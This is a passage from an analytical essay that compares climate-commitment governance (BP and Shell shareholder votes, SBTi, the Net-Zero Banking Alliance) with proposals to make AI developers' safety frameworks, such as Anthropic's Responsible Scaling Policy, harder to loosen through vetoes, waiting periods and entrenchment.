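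Shareholders could still vote on Lund, and his support fell from 95.9% in 2024 to 75.7%, according to Argus Media's *BP defends pivot in face of investor discontent* (2025). In a database of voting intentions kept by PRI, an investor network, AXA Investment Managers and the Norwegian pension company KLP both gave the lack of a climate vote as a reason for opposing him. Lund told the meeting that BP had sounded out investors representing 75% of its institutional shareholder base and that most didn't want such a vote. He was already planning to step down, so the protest had little effect on him, and it didn't bring back the targets.

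He may well have been right, because Shell asked its shareholders again and they supported the retreat. Shell had weakened its 2030 target and dropped a promise to cut the carbon intensity of its energy by 45% by 2035. The pensions magazine IPE reports that 78.2% of votes supported the new plan. This was well below the 2021 result, but support had already fallen to nearly 80% in 2022, before Shell weakened anything. The campaign group ACCR, which seems to count abstentions as dissent, puts the share of shareholders who didn't back the company at 26.7%, up from 23.4% the year before. Shell seems to have lost about three percentage points of support by weakening its targets.

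An advisory vote makes a company explain a retreat and shows how many investors object, but it probably won't stop the retreat. Shareholders have limited reason to defend a promise that mainly benefits other people. AI investors could similarly gain from a looser safety framework. At Anthropic, the co-founders could also decide an ordinary vote by themselves if they agreed, so outsiders would learn more from the result if the company published how the other shareholders had voted.

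### The rules that BP's board couldn't remove

In 2015 and 2019, BP's shareholders also passed binding resolutions that required the company to publish certain information about climate change, such as how it judges whether major new investments are consistent with the Paris Agreement. The 2019 resolution passed with 99.14% of the vote, according to S&P Global. Both were special resolutions, which made them part of the company's constitution. BP's *Notice of meeting* (2026) explains that a special resolution needs 75% of the votes cast, and the board needed another special resolution to revoke these two.

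BP's board tried to revoke the two resolutions in April 2026, arguing that new reporting laws had largely superseded them and that managers could spend their time better. The investment manager Rathbones replied that this wasn't a good enough reason to lose the 2019 resolution's link to the Paris Agreement, according to PRI's *Vote on Resolution 23 at BP P.L.C*. Lothian, a Scottish pension fund, objected to having to decide on both resolutions in one vote. The proposal to revoke them received only 47.47% of the vote, according to BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026).

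BP's shareholders had approved the 2022 plan by a large majority, yet the company weakened it within a year. The disclosure rules survived because the board, which could change the plan on its own, needed the shareholders' consent to remove them. The 75% requirement did not affect the result this time, since the proposal to remove the rules would also have failed under a simple majority.

But only a duty to disclose survived, not a target. The 2019 resolution also relies on the directors' judgment. They have to describe a strategy that they consider "in good faith" to be consistent with the Paris Agreement, so they could comply while producing more oil if they sincerely believed the two were compatible.

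BP's directors also have some control over which resolutions shareholders vote on. In 2026 they refused to put forward a resolution from the activist shareholder group Follow This, according to Alliance News' *BP shareholders reject management bid to cut climate impact reporting* (2026).

Losing the vote created a small duty to respond. Under the UK's corporate governance code, a company is expected to consult shareholders and report back within six months when at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation (ACCR, 2026). BP said it would do so. No AI developer's safety framework sets out a similar response to objections from the trustees or directors the developer consults.

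### A public register of targets

Some companies ask an outside body to check their climate targets. The best known of these bodies is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). A company first commits publicly to setting a target, then has two years to submit one that SBTi will approve.

SBTi used to delete companies that missed this deadline from its public list. In November 2022, S&P Global reports, it announced that it would keep them on the list with the label "commitment removed". Before that change, no one could tell from a single look at the list that a company had dropped out. Researchers have had to reconstruct the history, as Kaspereit did in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, using monthly copies of the list that the Internet Archive saved between 2015 and 2024.

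Reccessary's *Hundreds of firms drop SBTi net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* counted 239 companies with the new label, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart. But the label can make different situations look alike. Microsoft replied in *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that its goals hadn't changed since 2020 and that it still had an SBTi-approved nearer-term target. SBTi had removed Microsoft's commitment to get a net-zero target approved, which isn't the same as Microsoft abandoning its climate goals. A register of safety frameworks would need at least to distinguish a missed deadline from a loosened rule.

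SBTi also can't force a company to rejoin. Reccessary's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice as firms explore other net-zero* reports that few of the companies that had lost their place had returned, and some had turned to other programs. The French retailer Carrefour got its targets validated elsewhere, although its net-zero commitment leaves out supply-chain emissions and might not pass SBTi's test. If AI developers could choose among several evaluators, they too could look for one whose test they would pass.

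Approval of a target also doesn't show that the company will meet it. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* argues that the system rewards ambition over action, and that many companies with approved targets are still not cutting emissions fast enough. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a strict, independently approved framework that its own staff applied leniently.

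### The banks' shared rules

Companies can also adopt common rules that no member can loosen alone. Banks did this in 2021 through the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to TerraDaily.

Members could still leave the alliance. After Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, six major American banks quit, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the alliance issued guidance giving members more flexibility over their climate targets. More large banks still left, and in late August the alliance suspended its work and asked the remaining members to vote on its future. On October 3 it announced that they had voted to end it as a membership organization, and it closed immediately.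 Banks can still use its guidance, but they can no longer lose their membership for ignoring it.

The common rules therefore lasted only as long as the largest members were willing to stay. Each departure also gave the remaining members a reason to want weaker rules, because some of their competitors no longer had to follow the same limits. The adjustment clauses in AI developers' safety frameworks create a version of this problem even without an alliance.

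Shared rules can also create legal trouble. According to Insurance Journal (2025), some US lawmakers alleged that membership of the banking alliance broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. AI developers that jointly agreed not to release certain models could face the same accusation. A developer that wrote the same limit into its own framework would run less of that risk, but could remove the limit without asking other developers.

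## Proposals for making amendments harder

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's first policy, asked developers to ensure that changes to their safety frameworks don't happen "in a rushed or opaque way". Few people have since worked out what a stricter rule for amendments would require. Critics of particular amendments have mostly asked for notice and reasons, and several stricter measures appear to have no public advocates.

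### Requiring more people to agree

Anthropic could give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over amendments to its Responsible Scaling Policy by requiring the board to make them "with the approval of" the trustees instead of "in consultation with" them. The trustees already have to approve some Risk Reports and the choice of outside reviewers. Many people have complained that the Trust is weak, but none seems to have published this proposal. The equivalent at OpenAI would be a rule that the Safety and Security Committee must approve amendments.

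Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. They argue that procedural commitments like this impose little burden and would meaningfully increase accountability. Their example is about releases, but the same reasoning would support a trustee veto over amendments. How strict the veto was would depend on the trustees, and Mowshowitz sees little reason to have much confidence in the Trust, given who sits on it and how Anthropic has behaved.

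No one seems to advocate requiring a board supermajority either. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. With everyone present, an amendment needs four votes, so at least one must come from a director the Trust elected. A two-thirds rule would require five votes, at least two of them from the Trust's directors. A three-quarters rule would require six, at least three of them from the Trust's directors, but it would also let any two directors block an amendment that tightened the policy. Neither rule would have stopped version 3.0, which passed unanimously.

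Anthropic could instead let only independent directors vote on amendments, which would exclude the CEO and the president. Nobody appears to have proposed this for amendments in particular. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make the general argument, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, that separating the people who assess risks from those who make decisions helps to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other dangerous industries. Of the twelve frameworks they scored, only OpenAI's and Naver's clearly described a board committee responsible for AI risk. Most developers would therefore have to set up a committee before they could give it the vote on amendments.

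METR supports outside review of a draft, at least in general terms, since its 2023 proposal asked for "opportunities for third-party critique". Anthropic could extend its procedure for Risk Reports to give a reviewer each draft amendment, the test results behind it, and 30 days to comment publicly. The board could still ignore the review, but the public would be able to see that it had.

### Making a change wait

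Under a waiting period, a developer can make any change to its policy but must publish the change some time before it takes effect. The idea came up on web forums in May 2025, after Anthropic relaxed its standard on theft by insiders shortly before launching Claude Opus 4. One critic wanted a norm against substantially weakening a policy just as it is about to apply, unless the company has a satisfactory explanation. Another participant was less sure that late changes are wrong, but suggested that policies set a period for public comment before any change and thought even a short one might help.

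The two amendments from that spring show how much the length of the wait matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI published its new Preparedness Framework on April 15, a day before it released o3. The table shows when each text would have taken effect with the same publication date and a waiting period.

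| Waiting period | RSP 2.2 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | May 21, a day before the launch | April 22, 6 days after the release |
| 30 days | June 13, 22 days after the launch | May 15, 29 days after the release |
| 90 days | August 12, 82 days after the launch | July 14, 89 days after the release |

All three waiting periods would have delayed both amendments, but a delay only affects a release if the new text takes effect after it. With a 7-day wait, OpenAI's amendment would have taken effect after o3's release, but Anthropic's would still have taken effect before Claude Opus 4's. Delaying Anthropic's amendment past the release would have mattered more, because Claude Opus 4 might not have passed under the old text, while o3 probably would have. OpenAI could have released o3 on schedule after checking how persuasive it was, as the old framework required.

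A 30-day wait would have affected both amendments. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, justify interim measures, or hold the model for 22 days. A 90-day wait would have extended that hold to almost twelve weeks. For OpenAI, the longer wait would have made little difference, since the new framework would still have taken effect three days before the company launched its first High model on July 17.

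Companies would adapt to such a rule by publishing earlier. To launch on May 22 under a 30-day rule, Anthropic would have needed to publish the new footnote by April 22. The rule would not have delayed the launch if Anthropic already wanted the change by then. If it discovered the problem in May, the rule would have delayed the launch by up to three weeks, and outsiders would have learned that the launch and the amendment were connected.

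A long wait would be a nuisance in a year with as many edits as 2026. If Anthropic had needed to wait 90 days for every edit, on June 1 it would have had one policy in force and three newer versions pending. Thirty days looks like a better compromise, especially if edits that tighten the policy or correct typos are exempt. A 30-day wait might also give the trustees time to find a new director if the board tried to delete their veto, although such searches often take longer.

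A freeze would instead forbid amendments for a fixed period before a release, say, 30 days. The forum critic's norm is an informal version of this, but nobody seems to have proposed a fixed period. With a freeze alone, the company could still amend the policy without notice 31 days before a release. A freeze would also heavily restrict companies that release models often. A developer with a launch every 60 days could amend its policy only half the time.

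A simpler option would be to judge each model under the policy text in force when its final tests began. The company could then amend the policy whenever it liked, but the changes would not apply to the model it was about to release.

### Stricter rules for loosening

Many of these devices would be easier to accept if they applied only to changes that loosen the policy. The Paris climate agreement has a one-way rule, allowing a country to adjust its target at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Anthropic has a weaker version for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, promising to "strive to avoid" making the goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Whether the company keeps this promise depends on its motive, which outsiders can't observe, and the promise doesn't cover the thresholds or safeguards in the policy itself.

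Someone would have to decide which edits loosen the policy, and the changes in wording can be subtle. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google's frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" show them unredacted publications. Google's version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 has only the phrase "from historical rates". It also replaced three named internal councils with an unnamed "governance function". Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish change logs with reasons so that outsiders can tell adaptation from weakening, though this would not make it harder to loosen a policy.

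Many amendments loosen some requirements and tighten others. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP dropped the implied promise to pause and added Risk Reports. A board could split such a package, adopting the new duties immediately and sending the rest through the stricter procedure. The company might reply that the parts belong together. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that Anthropic couldn't have run its new Roadmap alongside the old policy, because teams need to know which set of goals comes first. He thinks the Risk Reports conflicted less with the old text.

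Sometimes a change to a single sentence loosens a policy in some cases and tightens it in others. Anthropic's April 2026 edit to its threshold for automated research lowered the required pace from 2.0 to 1.0 times the old average for a lab that could manage only 0.5 without AI. For a lab that could manage 1.5, the same edit raised the required pace from 2.0 to 3.0, so it can't be split into a loosening and a tightening.

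A developer could handle this by applying both texts during the waiting period and following whichever is stricter. The first lab would then reach the threshold at 1.0 and the second at 2.0. After the wait, only the new text would apply.

That solution fails when the two texts require opposite things. For example, when Anthropic stopped sending full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, it couldn't have both sent and withheld them. In such cases, it would be safest to treat any amendment that loosens something as a loosening, unless the trustees agree that it isn't one.

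A developer could also give loosened rules an expiry date, though no one seems to have proposed this for safety frameworks. If Anthropic had relaxed the insider standard for only twelve months, the old footnote would have returned in May 2026 unless the board, with a year's evidence, had voted to keep the looser rule. But renewal can become a formality. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions in the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

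### Whether the board could repeal the new rule

If Anthropic wrote any of these devices into the RSP, the board could generally delete it by the same procedure as any other part of the policy.

| Device | Public advocate | Could the board repeal it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee veto over amendments | None known | Yes, unless the veto also covers its own repeal |
| Board supermajority | None known | Yes, and it may not bind the board at all if it appears only in the policy |
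| Approval by independent directors only | None known for amendments | Yes, by a vote of the full board |
| Waiting period | Forum participants in 2025 | Yes, but the repeal could have to wait too |
| Freeze before a release | Forum critics, as an informal norm | Yes, except during a freeze |
| Outside review of a draft | METR, in general terms | Yes, though the rule could require a review of the repeal |
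| Stricter procedure for loosening | Forum critics, as an informal norm | Yes, unless its repeal counts as a loosening |
| Automatic expiry | None known | Yes, by renewing the loosened rule or deleting the date |
| Core terms in the charter | None known | No |

The procedure for amending a policy can also apply to changes to that procedure. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, has "fundamental bylaws" that change only if a body representing its community and three-quarters of its directors agree. The procedure for changing them is itself a fundamental bylaw. This protection is weaker in a voluntary policy, because directors who ignored the rule would mainly be breaking their own policy. But they would have to break it openly, whereas now they could remove the trustees' veto without breaking any rule.

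A two-thirds requirement written only into the RSP might also have no legal effect, because under Delaware law a majority of the directors at a valid meeting acts for the board unless the charter or bylaws require more. If the requirement were in the bylaws, the directors could probably remove it themselves.

A contract with the Trust would be harder to undo, because the board couldn't cancel it alone. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise a stockholder that it won't take specified actions without someone's approval. The Trust owns a share, so Anthropic could promise not to loosen the RSP without the trustees' consent.

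This consent would be even harder to remove if the charter made it a right attached to the Trust's own class of shares, because the Trust would then get a separate class vote on any proposal to remove it. Without that class vote, the co-founders could supply the stockholder majority themselves. Even the class vote might not be enough if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

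Thresholds and tests would be a poor choice for the charter, because Anthropic has needed to correct them several times a year. The rule for amending the policy is a better candidate because it is short and rarely needs updating, and it would protect the rest of the policy while still allowing it to change.

### The argument for entrenchment

Entrenching a safety framework means making it harder to change than the company's ordinary decisions. The argument for doing so has roughly five premises:

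1. A framework is more useful if it settles what a company will do before the decision becomes expensive.
2. The pressure to loosen a rule is greatest when the rule is about to apply.
3. The executives under that pressure can get the rule changed quickly.
4. Outsiders often can't tell an honest revision from a self-serving one.
5. A stricter procedure would prevent more harm from bad loosenings than it would cause by obstructing good ones.

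*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, an early critique, supports the first premise. It argues that defined risk thresholds make a company's commitments falsifiable and stop it from changing the standards it is judged by. Thresholds can't do that for long if the company is free to redefine them. But a framework can be useful without being rigid. Karnofsky credits the RSP with pushing Anthropic to build stronger defenses against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have, and thinks this happened mainly because everyone at the company knew that these defenses were a public goal and that leadership supported it.

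RSP 2.2 is decent evidence for the second and third premises, and the unexplained edits at xAI and Google support the fourth. The fifth is the hardest to establish. Suppose a company proposes ten changes that loosen its policy, two of them bad, and a veto would block one of the bad changes and two of the good ones. The veto would be worth having only if a bad change does more than twice as much harm as blocking a good one. That seems plausible for catastrophic risks, but nobody knows the real numbers. The case for a 30-day wait needs much weaker assumptions, because a wait only delays the good changes by a month.

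The largest loosening of a safety policy so far fits poorly with the argument for strong entrenchment. Mowshowitz, who accuses Anthropic of breaking important promises in version 3.0, writes that essentially no one wanted the company to keep them merely because it had made them, even if that led to a pause that made no sense. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of the company's sharper critics, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wanted the company held accountable, saying its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment it could not back out of later.

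A veto would therefore have preserved a policy that even some leading critics thought Anthropic should abandon. A waiting period would have served these critics better, because they could have questioned the company about its promises before the new policy took effect. It would also have given some warning to people who had joined or supported Anthropic because of the old policy.

### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

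In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky's central claim is that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but he doesn't want people to treat every loosening as suspect. He says he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before it appeared, and that "we can revise anytime" doesn't describe the process.

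That is evidence that Anthropic already had a good deal of informal friction, but it was uneven. The rewrite took a year of argument, while Anthropic changed the insider standard 44 days after the previous version of the policy. Informal friction seems to slow the changes people notice, so a formal rule would make the most difference to small edits.

The science behind the early rules was poor. METR warned in 2023 that researchers might not find tests that reliably catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Anthropic describes the RSP as an attempt to deal with risks "that are not present at the time the policy is written". Karnofsky gives the example of chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had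 no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had expected a clearer line between safe and dangerous models, but the uncertain zone between them has turned out to be very wide.

This is a strong reason not to fix thresholds for years at a time, but a much weaker reason to let a company change them overnight, since a company can usually wait a month to act on better science. Mowshowitz also points out that anyone who doesn't want to make a binding commitment can say they might choose badly and regret it.

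### Companies may promise less

If a company can't easily take a promise back, it may promise less in the first place. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had thought of later revisions the way the critics do. The frameworks that companies write for legal compliance are also evidence of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei defended both that document and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility.

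The objection is probably right about some promises. But companies can already retreat from their commitments whenever they like, and they still haven't promised very much. Most have made vague commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and Anthropic's got the highest score, 34%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the frameworks on each point would have scored 54%.

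A smaller promise can also be worth more if people know what it means. Sam Bowman of Anthropic described version 3.0 as an attempt to find the firm commitments with the most leverage in a political environment that was worse than the company had expected. Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with it. Anthropic could partly address this objection by marking a few commitments as firm, giving them a stricter amendment rule, and leaving the rest easy to change.

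### Staff may deny that a model has crossed a threshold

Strict rules can also distort the judgments that trigger them. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure under the old policy to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company's judgments were unreasonable. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on its exception for reckless rivals, it would have been similarly tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

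In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, which no longer triggered an automatic pause. The announcement fits this account, but it is only moderate evidence because the company also had legal reasons to tell investors.

A stricter amendment rule adds to this pressure by making it harder for the developer to amend the policy honestly. A waiting period would add less pressure than a veto, because it only delays an amendment. A developer that adopted a veto would also need to protect the threshold decision, for example by letting an outside reviewer or the trustees make it.

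### One company's restraint may not reduce the total risk

Finally, Karnofsky argues that a pause by Anthropic alone might do little good. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity, and that in the current political climate it would make Anthropic look alarmist. Amodei similarly argues that Anthropic has far more influence on other companies' safety practices when it is at the frontier. If they are right, a rule that held Anthropic to a unilateral pause could shift development to less careful companies.

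Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to Anthropic's approach if its methods can solve the safety problem than if the problem is much harder. In his April post, he also worried that one company publicly accepting the race makes others less willing to make sacrifices and encourages those who want to go ahead regardless. Both effects are plausible. Which is larger is hard to say and probably depends on how far ahead the company is, since a leader with a six-month advantage can pause for a month without losing its place.

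Mowshowitz sees more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later, and Anthropic's voluntary delay of its next training run fits that view. But he doubts such promises because companies can drop them, and entrenchment is meant to solve that problem.

The objection is stronger against entrenching an unconditional promise to pause than against entrenching one that already allows for competitors. METR's 2023 proposal included an exception that let a developer continue in some cases if other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted the alternatives, including pushing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who helped METR with the proposal, now thinks the language about immediate danger was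 too strong, because a company may have to decide while the evidence is still unclear. A developer could soften the wording and still require the trustees' consent to remove the duty to tell people.
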